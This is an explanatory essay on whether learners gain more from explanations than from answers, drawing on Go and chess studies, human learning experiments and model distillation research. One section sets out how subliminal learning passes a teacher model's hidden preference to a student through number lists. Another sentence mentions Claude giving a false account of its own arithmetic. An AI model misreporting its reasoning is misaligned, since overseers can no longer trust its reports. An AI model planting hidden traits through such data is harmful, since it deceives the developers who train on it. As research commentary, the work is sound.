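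gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

If the program's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 50%, the gap is 5 percentage points. The average gap was 3.52 points, but the median was 1.68, so a minority of poor moves accounted for much of the average.

The gap between professionals' play and the program's narrowed only slightly after AlphaGo's victory. It narrowed much more after Leela Zero's release, but only for each player's first fifty moves. From the 51st move to the 140th, professionals played no closer to the program's standard than they had before AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues suggest that later positions are too complex, and vary too much from game to game, for players to learn new strategies from them.

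They also used military service as a natural experiment. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army had little access to AI programs or to computers fast enough to run them. The researchers treated players who lacked access for at least six months as one group and everyone else as another. For each group, they fitted

gapᵢₜ = αᵢ + τₜ + εᵢₜ

where gapᵢₜ is player i's average gap in month t over his first fifty moves. The term αᵢ allows for some players always being better than others, τₜ is what the group's players had in common that month, and εᵢₜ is whatever is left over. A falling τ therefore means that the same players were improving, and can't come from weak players retiring.

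For players with access, most monthly effects were statistically insignificant before Leela Zero and significant afterwards, as their gap shrank. For players in the army, the effect was significant only in April 2018, and the overall trend stayed fairly flat.

A significant change in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't by themselves show that the groups differ. Players in the army could enter at most one tournament a month, so their monthly averages are much less precise. Suppose a month includes 200 players with access and 10 in the army, each with equally variable results. The margin of error would be about four and a half times as large for the army group, so the same improvement might not be significant in that group. Shin and colleagues report that a direct comparison of how much each group changed supports their conclusion, which is better evidence than the two separate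 trends.

### What the comparison group lacked

Even if the two groups did differ, military service took away much more than search lines. Players in the army also had no recommended moves or winning probabilities from a program, less time to study, and fewer serious games, and they missed the discoveries their colleagues were making and discussing. So the comparison suggests that access to something in professional Go helped after 2017, but it can't show what.

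The comparison of AlphaGo with Leela Zero is closer to a test of answers against explanations, but several things changed at once here too. Players could see AlphaGo's moves only in the positions from its published games, which numbered little more than a hundred by the summer of 2017. They could use Leela Zero to analyse any position, including those from their own defeats, and could play against it all day. They also had more time, since the period after Leela Zero lasted 29 months in the data and the period after AlphaGo lasted 19. Some of the later improvement could come from AlphaGo's moves, if professionals needed a couple of years to learn from them.

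The "reasoning processes" that Shin and colleagues describe are scores and search lines, which are mostly predictions. Leela Zero's output didn't explain why a move was good. The result therefore suggests that people learn more from scored answers and search lines on request than from a small collection of moves alone, which is compatible with benelliott's view.

Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by giving players of similar strength different versions of one program. The first version would show only the best move in any position. The second would add scores for the alternatives, and the third would also add continuations. All the players could check as many positions as they liked, so any differences in their improvement would come from the extra information. No one seems to have run this experiment with Go professionals.

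There is some indirect evidence about the first version. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier research by Gaessler and Piezunka on the chess computers of the 1970s to 1990s. These computers gave only a single move, but players who could practise with them still improved if they were weaker than the computer. Moves alone can apparently teach people who can get as many as they want. That makes it more likely that Go players learned little from AlphaGo because they couldn't play against it, rather than because it showed no continuations.

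### A second look at the same change

Choi and colleagues studied the first thirty moves of 24,973 major professional games from 2015 to 2019. They put the decisive date earlier, in February 2017, when an update to the program Leela introduced a method similar to AlphaGo's. Before then, professionals' opening moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's choice. Afterwards, the gap was 0.756 points smaller, a drop of about 30%.

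If players could already learn from Leela in February 2017, the last eight months of what Shin and colleagues treated as the AlphaGo period belong in the later period. But the two studies conflict less than their dates suggest. In the trend Choi and colleagues fitted, the improvement was only about 0.2 points in the second quarter of 2017 and grew by about 0.12 points each quarter after that. Most of the improvement therefore came after Leela Zero's release, though a straight line can't show exactly when players began to learn.

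Choi and colleagues didn't know which players used AI programs, so they compared players under 27, who they expected to use the programs more, with older players. The younger group improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more. Players from China and South Korea also improved more than players from Japan, where there was less interest in AlphaGo. The researchers acknowledge that they had no comparison group they could be sure didn't use the programs, and they think their estimates are too low because the older players were learning from programs too.

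The players' moves also came closer to the program's recommendations. Compared with older players, younger ones became 3.1 percentage points more likely to play its first choice, but only 1.8 points more likely to play one of its top five. So some of them must have switched from another top-five move to the first choice. We would expect this if they were learning which moves the program recommends, which they could have learned even from a program that showed no scores or continuations.

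Choi and colleagues tried to rule out that players had improved only because they practiced more. They found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a much weaker Go program. But Crazy Stone's Elo rating was just under 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best professionals. By the usual formula, a player rated 1,800 points lower should win about one game in 30,000. A professional would gain almost nothing from practicing against such a weak opponent, so this result doesn't show how much they would gain from practicing against one that always beats them.

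### Whether the professionals understood or copied

All this improvement could in principle come from memory. A professional who had memorised the openings Leela Zero plays most often would play better moves without knowing more about why they were good. Shin, Kim and colleagues tested this explanation in a larger 2023 study, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. They found that the quality of play had been fairly flat for 66 years before it rose sharply. They scored the moves with a different program, KataGo, so the improvement wasn't just a result of grading players by the program many of them had studied.

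If players had only memorised the program's best moves, their other moves shouldn't have improved. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's choice, when a memorised sequence should no longer apply, also improved. By the 21st move, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game in the data, but play also improved between the 21st and 50th moves.

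These tests make it unlikely that professionals were only reciting whole openings, but they are less good at ruling out memory for parts of the board. Much of the opening in Go consists of separate exchanges in the four corners, and a player can know each exchange by heart even if nobody has combined them before. Ten familiar patterns for each corner give 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations. A player may also have memorised how to punish a common mistake, so an opponent's departure from the best move may not surprise him.

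Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, found that professionals now choose from fewer of these patterns. They studied games from 2003 to 2021 and defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For fifteen years, the four most popular patterns had made up 8 to 13% of those played. After 2017, the top four's share rose to as much as 37%. The most popular pattern in this later period had almost never appeared before, but it soon made up 18.7% of the total.

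The strongest players changed the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. *The dual edges of AI* attributes this difference to understanding, since the programs don't explain why a pattern is better and a player has to be good enough to work it out. That is plausible, but strong players may instead prepare more thoroughly or copy more accurately. In the study of the first thirty moves, the weakest players' moves improved slightly more than those of the strongest. The two results measure different things, the popularity of patterns and the quality of moves, and neither measures understanding directly.

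Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best Go players, used to replay games with other professionals and discuss which moves were mistakes. In interviews from 2019 and 2021 that Choi and colleagues quote, he said that AI programs had made these discussions almost meaningless. If his winning probability drops from 60% to 40%, he knows that he has made an error. He called following these probabilities "the new way I learn". He had replaced other experts' explanations with a machine's predictions, and thought he was better off. But he already knew more about Go than almost anyone, and could probably supply many of the missing reasons himself.

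In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2022 interview in The Gradient, the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that engines bring out the key points of a position but never the key point itself. To find it, he has engines play many games from the same position under different conditions. If White keeps winning after trading queens and keeps struggling when they stay on, Sadler can conclude that White should trade them. He is much like the student who may ask an engine to score any position but may not ask why. The method works for him because, as a grandmaster, he has a good idea of which conditions to vary.

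Sadler also describes people going beyond the answers they had. Peter Heine Nielsen, an assistant to the world champion Magnus Carlsen, told him that Carlsen's team had found an idea by reasoning that since AlphaZero tended to play one thing, it might play another. Sadler had never seen AlphaZero play that idea. If it was a good one, the team had learned something from AlphaZero's games that wasn't in any of them. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's search lines also solved more new positions afterwards, but without a comparison group we can't tell what helped them.

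### Adding reasons to a recommended move

Sadler was less impressed by reasons a program writes for its user. DecodeChess, a service that put the engine Stockfish's analysis into words, gave him one very good insight along with about fifty irrelevant ones. A beginner probably can't pick out the good one as a grandmaster can, but has more to learn from simple reasons than a grandmaster does.

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, ran an experiment with 60 online volunteers who knew the rules of chess but weren't experts. For three days in a row, each of them played nine short endgames against Stockfish, all of which they could win in fewer than five moves with best play. The middle three games each day were lessons, and the other six were tests without help. The researchers assigned the volunteers at random to four groups, which differed in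 what they saw during the lessons:

- **No help:** These players saw only the board.
- **Hints:** Stockfish's best move was highlighted on the board, with no reason for it.
- **Engine reasons:** The same highlighted move came with a sentence about the factors that counted most in Stockfish's evaluation, such as the safety of the king or a pawn that could advance freely.
- **Fuller reasons:** The sentence could also mention that the move captured a piece, gave check or led to checkmate.

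The hints group therefore had the same recommended moves as the two groups with reasons, which is exactly the comparison that the Go studies lack. The researchers measured how many test games the players won, with half a point for a draw or for reaching the limit of ten moves. They also measured how each move ranked among all those available:

| Comparison | Games won | Rank of moves |
|---|---|---|
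| Fuller reasons against no help | Better | Better |
| Fuller reasons against hints | Better | No significant difference |
| Fuller reasons against engine reasons | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Engine reasons against hints | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Engine reasons against no help | No significant difference | No significant difference |

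Hints alone didn't produce a significant improvement over no help either. Players with fuller reasons won more games than players with hints, which is the clearest evidence that reasons add something to answers. But with about fifteen people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so the insignificant results don't show that engine reasons are useless. The fuller reasons also weren't significantly better than the engine reasons, so the experiment can't show that the extra information caused the improvement.

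If the reasons did help, much of their content was predictive. "This leads to checkmate" is a short search line in words. The hints group could have learned the same thing from seeing the next two moves played out on the board, and Das and Chernova suggest testing animations of future moves for this reason. In the groups given reasons, the program could also warn players who proposed a move from the worst third of those available. Such a warning is another answer, one that highlighting the best move doesn't provide.

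The experiment also separates faithful reasons from useful ones. The engine reasons came from factors in Stockfish's own evaluation, but engines of that generation relied heavily on search to correct a crude evaluation, so a true sentence about king safety might leave out what had decided the move. The researchers added captures, checks and checkmates to the reasons because people find these easier to use, even though checkmate, for example, was not a factor in Stockfish's evaluation.

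Every day, the players who received fuller reasons rated their own progress higher than the hints group did. On the second and third days, they also rated it higher than the group with engine reasons did, although their results were not significantly better. This is another sign that learners can't easily judge how much an explanation has taught them.

### Rules that helped and rules that harmed

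Ai and colleagues applied Michie's standard directly, in a game simple enough for a person to master. They used a program that had learned to win at noughts and crosses, and whose strategy consisted of rules that people could read. Their early trials with the ordinary game found no consistent benefit from explanations, partly because most adults already played it well. They therefore disguised it as a game about islands. Players take turns occupying nine territories, and win by holding all three territories on an island or three that produce the same resource. The possible wins correspond exactly to the rows, columns and diagonals of noughts and crosses, but few people would recognise them.

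The program's rules count pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty, so it threatens to win on the next move. The rules for a player who can force a win are roughly as follows:

1. To win in one move, complete a line.
2. To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. He can block only one of them.
3. To win in three, make a move that gives you one pair, so that your opponent has to block it. His block must leave him without a pair and let you continue with rule 2.

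Suppose X holds the top left corner of an ordinary board, O holds the top middle square, and it is X's turn. X takes the centre, threatening to complete a diagonal, and O has to block in the bottom right corner. X then takes the middle square on the left, which threatens the left column and the middle row, and O can block only one. The third rule leads to this win, but X has to imagine O's reply and his own next move to tell whether it applies.

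During the lesson, participants chose between two moves in each of nine positions and then learned which was right. Half also saw an explanation in words and pictures, for example that the right move gave them two pairs and left the opponent with none. The other half had the same kind of positions and the same feedback, but no explanations. The researchers had introduced everyone to pairs beforehand, so the comparison group already had the main concept and lacked only the explanation of how each move used it.

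The main comparison involved 58 online participants, 29 in each group, who had scored neither very high nor very low before the lesson. On positions winnable in two moves, the people with explanations did better afterwards (p = 0.028). On positions winnable in one move, the explanations made no clear difference, since it is easy to see how to complete a line. On positions that took three moves, the people with explanations got worse (p = 0.005).

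The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. Testing three kinds of position gave three chances for a result to look significant by luck. A common correction multiplies each p-value by three. The harm then remains significant at 0.015, but the benefit's p-value rises to 0.084, above the usual limit of 0.05. A student sample was too small to help, because only nine students had suitable starting scores and only two of those were in the comparison group.

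Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". On their account, an explanation helps only if its rules are short enough to learn and easier to apply than solving the problem from scratch. The first rule saves no work, and the third is too long to learn. When asked to describe their strategies, online participants rarely got more than two of the third rule's seven parts right, and students rarely got more than four.

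They measure the difficulty of learning a rule by how many rules of that length a learner might have to consider. With the ingredients that their program had, a rule of n parts has about

4ⁿ × 2³ⁿ = 32ⁿ

possible forms. That gives about a thousand possibilities for two parts, a million for four and 34 billion for seven. People probably don't search through rules like this, but the calculation shows how quickly the task grows when a learner has to work out a general rule from comments on particular moves. The participants saw such comments rather than the program's whole strategy, so their lesson was closer to a set of traces than to a statement of the rule.

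The researchers think the third rule did harm because people learned only part of it. A player who remembers to make a pair, but not that the opponent's block must leave the opponent without one, may give up a winning position. A player without any rule would have had to work out a move from the board. But to estimate how many parts of a rule people can learn, the researchers used the same participants whose scores this limit is supposed to explain. A better test would use the limit to predict which explanations will harm a new group's performance.

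The third rule is correct, because it is true of the game, and faithful, because the program used it. Ai and colleagues suggest that it might have helped someone with more practice, or someone who had first learned the second rule thoroughly. They recommend teaching a long rule in small steps.

### Explanations with and without the answer

Outside games, people usually have less practice with a subject and no opponent to exploit their mistakes. They can also accept an AI's advice without learning anything from it. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested how this affects what people learn from explanations. Participants made decisions about nutrition with advice from a simulated AI.

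In the first experiment, people saw a recommended answer and an explanation before they chose. In the second, they made an initial choice before seeing both. People made better decisions with this help than without it, but neither arrangement taught them anything they could use later. In a third experiment, the researchers showed only the explanation, so people had to work out the answer themselves. This time they made better decisions and also learned.

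An ideal reasoner would never do worse by receiving an answer along with an explanation, because they could ignore the answer. Real people, however, seem to ignore the explanation once they have the answer. If so, the value of an explanation depends partly on what else the learner receives, and an experiment that always shows explanations with answers may make the explanations look useless.

But explanations can still help people learn when they come with answers. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2023), Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues had about 1,200 people practise school mathematics problems online. Some saw only the correct answers, while others also saw explanations from a language model. The people who saw explanations did better on a later test without help, especially if they had tried the practice problems before seeing an explanation. Because the comparison group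 lacked only the explanations, this is one of the most direct tests of whether explanations add anything to answers. Perhaps the results differed from those of the nutrition experiments because people practising mathematics expect to need the method again.

That study used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so their explanations should be at least as accurate. But students won't necessarily work harder to understand them.

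*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial in which nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics in class. One group had only their usual materials. A second could also ask GPT-4 anything, including the answer. A third used a version of GPT-4 that had solutions and advice from teachers to draw on and was instructed to give hints without giving the answer away.

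During practice, the students who could ask GPT-4 anything scored 48% higher than those without it, and the students with hints scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the students who had been able to ask anything scored 17% lower than those who had never had GPT-4. The students with hints did about as well as those who had never had it, so the hints avoided most of the harm.

This study tests learning better than most because it took place in real lessons and ended with an exam, but it is less informative about explanations because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in several ways at once. The version that gave hints withheld the final answer, and it also made fewer mistakes because it had correct solutions to work from. Students with the other version could also ask for full explanations, though many probably preferred to ask for the answer.

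Wrong explanations can do harm even when the answers are right. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues had 160 people make decisions with help from an AI system. When incorrect explanations accompanied correct advice, people picked up faulty reasoning and performed worse when they later worked without the system. The correct advice may have made the explanations more convincing.

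The explanations in this experiment were wrong about the task itself, unlike Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59, so anyone who learned from them repeated the mistake on new cases. A learner who saw only correct answers would at least have had no wrong method to apply.

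## What AI models learn from other models' reasoning

Neural networks allow a more controlled comparison than people do. A researcher can make three identical copies of an untrained network and train them on the same questions and answers. One copy gets nothing else, another also gets the steps that lead to each answer, and the third gets steps that the researcher has altered. Unlike Go professionals, the copies start with no knowledge of the subject and can't pick up ideas from colleagues. If one copy then does better on new questions, the steps are almost certainly the reason.

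In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the output of another (the teacher). Training adjusts the student's weights to make each token (a word or part of a word) of the teacher's text more probable. A student trained on reasoning traces therefore has much more text to learn from than one trained on answers alone. It also usually writes its own trace before answering a test question, which gives it more steps of calculation. Either difference could improve its results even if the reasoning itself taught it nothing. Training students on altered traces helps to check this.

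### Gains from traces

In *Distilling Step-by-Step* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues had a large language model write a reason for each label in a set of examples. They then trained small models to produce the label and, as a separate task, the reason. On one benchmark, a small model with 770 million parameters beat a model with 540 billion after training on only 80% of the available examples. When trained on labels alone, the same small model struggled to do this even with all the examples. The small models didn't have to write reasons during the test, so extra computation at that point can't explain the gain.

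The log of a search algorithm can also serve as a trace. In *Beyond A* (2024), Lehnert and colleagues used logs of A-star, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a maze. For each square it reaches, A-star adds the number of steps taken so far, g, to an estimate of the steps remaining, h, which ignores any walls:

f = g + h

A-star always continues from the square with the lowest total, which adds the steps taken from the start to the columns and rows remaining to the exit. If a square is 5 steps from the start, and the exit is 3 columns across and 4 rows up, the total is 5 + 7 = 12. The log lists the squares with these numbers in the order A-star examined them, including the dead ends. Networks that learned to write the log and then the route did better than networks trained only on routes, even when the route-only networks were five to ten times larger and had ten times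 as many examples.

In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained smaller language models on about 800,000 examples of output curated with the help of its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the questions from AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it mainly for correct answers and showed it no reasoning traces. That version solved 47.0%.

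This is close to the test of benelliott's view in which a learner can have any answer scored but can't ask why. The model learned a lot from scored answers and more from traces. But R1 had learned to reason largely from rewards for correct answers. So answers were enough for a model to discover the reasoning, and training on traces passed it on with less compute.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, showed that a model can learn from another model's reasoning with relatively few examples. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of R1's reasoning traces and answers, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 5 of the 30 questions to 17.

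When a company hides its model's reasoning, other developers can have a model invent traces to fit the published answers. *TraceForge* (2026) compares traces from different sources while holding the answers fixed. It also describes earlier work in which invented traces taught student models more than answers alone, and sometimes more than the original traces, though they worked less well for programming. However, *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites a controlled study in which reasons written by a model that already knew the correct answer made distillation worse. An invented trace can't be a faithful record of the teacher's reasoning, but it may still be useful if its steps would lead to the answer.

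*ContraPrompt* (2026) measures the value of reasoning traces without changing the model's weights. Its program compares a worse and a better attempt at the same question, derives a rule from the difference, and adds the rule to the model's instructions. When the program was given only the final answers, performance fell by 16% in relative terms, as much as when the comparisons were removed altogether. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) also finds that traces add useful information to answers marked right or wrong, but the benefit is uneven.

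### Logs from the wrong maze

These gains don't show that students use the meaning of the steps. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), using maze logs like Lehnert's. They trained new networks on 500,000 mazes, each 30 by 30 squares. One network saw only the routes, and another saw a correct A-star log before each route. For a third, they shuffled the logs among the mazes, so the network saw the correct route for each maze after the log of a search through a different maze.

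They later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a language model that already had general training, using 50,000 mazes and logs in plain English. All the training mazes in this table were free of loops, and the figures are the percentages of test mazes that each student solved:

| Student | What it trained on | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with long corridors | Caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
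| New network | Routes only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| New network | Correct logs | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| New network | Swapped logs | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Routes only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct logs | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Swapped logs | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Swapped logs helped the new networks about as much as correct ones did. A network trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log for the maze it was solving, but it usually found the right route, so it can't have found the route by carrying out the search in its log. Under the theory of CoT information, which assumes that traces contain true steps, traces unrelated to the answers provide no benefit, so the improvement must have another source.

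The networks may have learned about mazes in general. A swapped log is still a correct record of a search, and half a million of them contain a lot of information about which squares are next to each other and how distances add up. Writing any long log may also give a network time to work out the route. Training a fourth network on equally long strings of meaningless symbols would help to separate these explanations.

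The results for Qwen3-8B are quite different. Training on routes alone made it almost perfect on familiar mazes, so traces could add little there. On mazes with long corridors, correct traces raised its score from 78.2% to 99.3%, while swapped traces did no better than routes alone. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with the others, and note that swapped traces greatly improved on the original model, which solved only 1.3% of familiar mazes. But a fair test of what a trace adds compares the student with one trained on the same answers without it. Compared with routes alone, swapped traces made Qwen3-8B slightly worse on loop-free mazes and much worse on caves. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that the meaning of a trace can matter once a student has the basic skills.

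Valmeekam and colleagues also tried swapping only some of the logs. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the proportion of swapped logs approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness in traces. This is plausible, since a student model that can't distinguish matching logs from swapped ones can't learn when to use them. The finding also resembles the theoretical result that mixing two sources of correct traces can make learning much harder.

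Even a student trained only on correct logs may not depend on them. One such student was tested on mazes that needed longer logs than any in its training. It solved 16.2% of the hardest group, and only about half of those solutions followed a valid log. In another case, further training that rewarded correct routes raised a student's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

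### Damaging the steps and damaging their order

Li and colleagues altered traces in more ways, using mathematics problems. They started with 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model from Alibaba, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on several damaged versions. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
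| Undamaged | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Expressions such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| Steps in random order | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

(Li and colleagues give 56.7% for the original model, but the four scores they list for it average 54.2%.)

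A student model can benefit from reasoning traces that reach wrong answers. A long attempt may contain many good steps before its mistake, so this doesn't show that the content of the steps is irrelevant. The student did nearly as well without expressions such as "wait" in the traces, so these words alone evidently don't make a model go back and check its work.

Replacing digits with random ones tests whether the student needs correct arithmetic in the examples it learns from. The student did well even with 70% of the digits replaced, but its performance collapsed when all of them were replaced. If the final answers were scrambled too, as the description suggests, a student that imitated these examples would learn to give random answers.

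Deleting the steps left a complete solution with explanations, but removed the false starts and checks that came before it. Students trained on these solutions did worse than the original model, though this may be partly because they wrote shorter responses and had less room to calculate. Replacing steps with ones from other problems avoids this difficulty, because the traces stay about as long. These students wrote long responses full of checking and second thoughts, but their scores were the lowest apart from the all-random digits, so extra tokens are not enough by themselves. Shuffling the steps kept them all on the right problem and changed only their order, but still removed most of the gain.

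Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. That seems too strong a claim about learning in general. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve 84.8% of the problems in one of the four tests, so it knew plenty of mathematics. The traces mainly taught it when to check a result or try another approach, which it could learn even from examples with bad arithmetic. A student that had to learn addition from those examples would have learned it incorrectly. Two of the tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so differences of three or four points in the average could be due to chance.

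### What the extra tokens do

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that writes more before answering can do more computation. Li and colleagues' student model wrote an average of 825 tokens per AIME question before training on undamaged reasoning traces and 15,902 afterward.

The two sets of experiments seem to conflict about whether this is enough, since logs from the wrong maze helped the new networks but steps from the wrong problems harmed the mathematics student. However, each swapped maze log was coherent throughout, while Li and colleagues mixed steps from different problems within one trace. Their student learned to refer to earlier steps that didn't exist. Perhaps extra tokens help only when a student can learn a consistent way to use them.

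One use of reasoning tokens is to store intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols from the training traces and found little effect on performance. In one multiplication task, the student models did even better when special tokens with no ordinary meaning stood for the intermediate numbers. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that researchers should treat reasoning tokens as the stored state of a calculation, not as English sentences. If that is right, a trace can be very useful to a student model without being an explanation that a person could follow.

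### What the wrong options reveal

A model's predictions can also carry more information than its top answer alone. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues showed this in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which trained student models on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible answer. A network that sorts photographs might give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the chance of its being a carrot. The student can learn from these probabilities which things look alike, information that the label "car" doesn't contain.

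These probabilities are often too small to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues increased them with a setting called temperature. They raised each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Suppose a teacher model is given an image of a handwritten 2 and assigns probabilities of 0.99 to 2, 0.0099 to 3 and 0.0001 to 7. At a temperature of 2, the student is trained on the square roots of these numbers, rescaled to about 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

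"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes an experiment in which a student model learned to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher model's scores, with every picture of a 3 removed from the student's training set. After a correction for how rarely it predicted a 3, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what they look like from the teacher's scores for 3 on pictures of other digits. Labels could not have taught it this, because none of them was a 3. The scores contain no explanation, so this is one of the best examples for the view that predictions are all there is to learn.

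### A preference hidden in numbers

A teacher's answers can also reveal something about the teacher that has nothing to do with the subject. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download:

1. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, such as wolves.
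2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and threw away any reply that contained something else.
3. They trained a student on 10,000 of these replies. The student was a copy of the same model without the instruction about wolves.
4. They asked the student questions such as "What is your favourite animal?"

Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% with its default instructions, depending on the training settings. The figure reached 97.9% when the model was trained and tested with instructions that called it ChatGPT. Other researchers have found the same effect when the teacher writes code or chains of thought, so a reasoning trace can pass on preferences that its words don't express.

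The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting as the same model. A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, illustrates this. Its preference for wolves is w₁, and the number it writes is w₁ + w₂. Training the teacher to prefer wolves raises w₁ by 1, so its number also rises by 1. A student with the same starting weights is trained only on the higher number. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally until its number matches the teacher's, so each rises by 0.5. The student has gained half of the teacher's added preference for wolves from training data that never mentioned them.

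In a different model, the number might be w₂ − w₁. Training a student of this kind to match the higher number would raise w₂ and lower w₁, which would weaken its preference for wolves.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let Δ be a small change in the teacher's weights, and let J describe how strongly each weight affects each output. The student's first step in training is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and

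Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, then, the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever questions it trains on. If the two models start with different weights, each has its own J, so the guarantee no longer holds. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the proof covers only one step, while real training takes many.

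*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a related account for teachers that get their preference from an instruction. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a direction much like one of the concept vectors from AlphaZero. Training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in a similar direction, and undoing this shift removed more than half of the student's new preference. The same idea corresponds to a different direction in a different model, and that direction has different side effects on the numbers the model writes.

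A shared starting model helps greatly but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that when the teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a comparison group, and their median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were trained on text in a different order, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

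Tang and colleagues also found that part of the hidden signal can be quite simple. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones of the same frequencies, which still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models. This is surprising because shuffling the numbers had destroyed the effect in the original work, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026).

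Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that it is usually absent when all the weights can change, and that restricting the changes makes it stronger. This may be because imitating the teacher's bias is easier for a restricted student than memorising the pattern of numbers the bias produces. But Tang and colleagues produced subliminal learning without LoRA, as did *Subliminal Steering* (2026).

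Subliminal learning supports benelliott's claim that predictions contain more than people notice, but it also shows that what can be learned from them depends heavily on the learner. A copy of the teacher model can pick up a preference for wolves from a list of numbers that a person may learn nothing from.

### Students that read for meaning

People read a reason for its meaning and can reject it if it makes no sense, whereas training adjusts a model's weights to make the text more probable. Someone who received a log from the wrong maze would soon notice that its path went through a wall. If they trusted it anyway, it would probably mislead them, as incorrect explanations misled people who received them alongside correct advice. The success of training models on swapped logs is therefore weak evidence that people could learn from irrelevant reasons.

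The savings from correct traces are more likely to apply to people, who can't study half a million mazes. People can also learn from a teacher's scores if there are few enough to read. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, a teacher that preferred bears put bear-related words among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. A person who saw only the text would miss this, but might notice it in a list of the other likely tokens.

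Language models that read an explanation in their instructions are more comparable to human readers than models trained on it. Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations explained*, tested three models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average accuracy was 50% without explanations and 61% with explanations written by people. Three models wrote explanations against the correct answer, and the explanations from two of them lowered accuracy to 42%. So the meaning of the explanations affected the answers of the models that read them.

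The helpful explanations were written with knowledge of the correct answer, however, and may have given it away. Zaninello and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing words that revealed the answer, but "these two things can't happen at once" still points to a contradiction. One model's explanations raised accuracy to 95%, perhaps more because of such clues than because of new understanding. The experiment also tested each explanation only on the question it was written for, so it doesn't show that the readers learned anything they could apply to other questions.

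A distilled model's reasoning can contain mistakes that don't show in its answers. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked a medical model's reasoning steps before and after distillation. On 784 questions that the model answered correctly both times, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, excluding steps that were too uncertain to judge. A medical student who studied the reasoning on these questions would have met many more errors after distillation, even though the answers were still correct.
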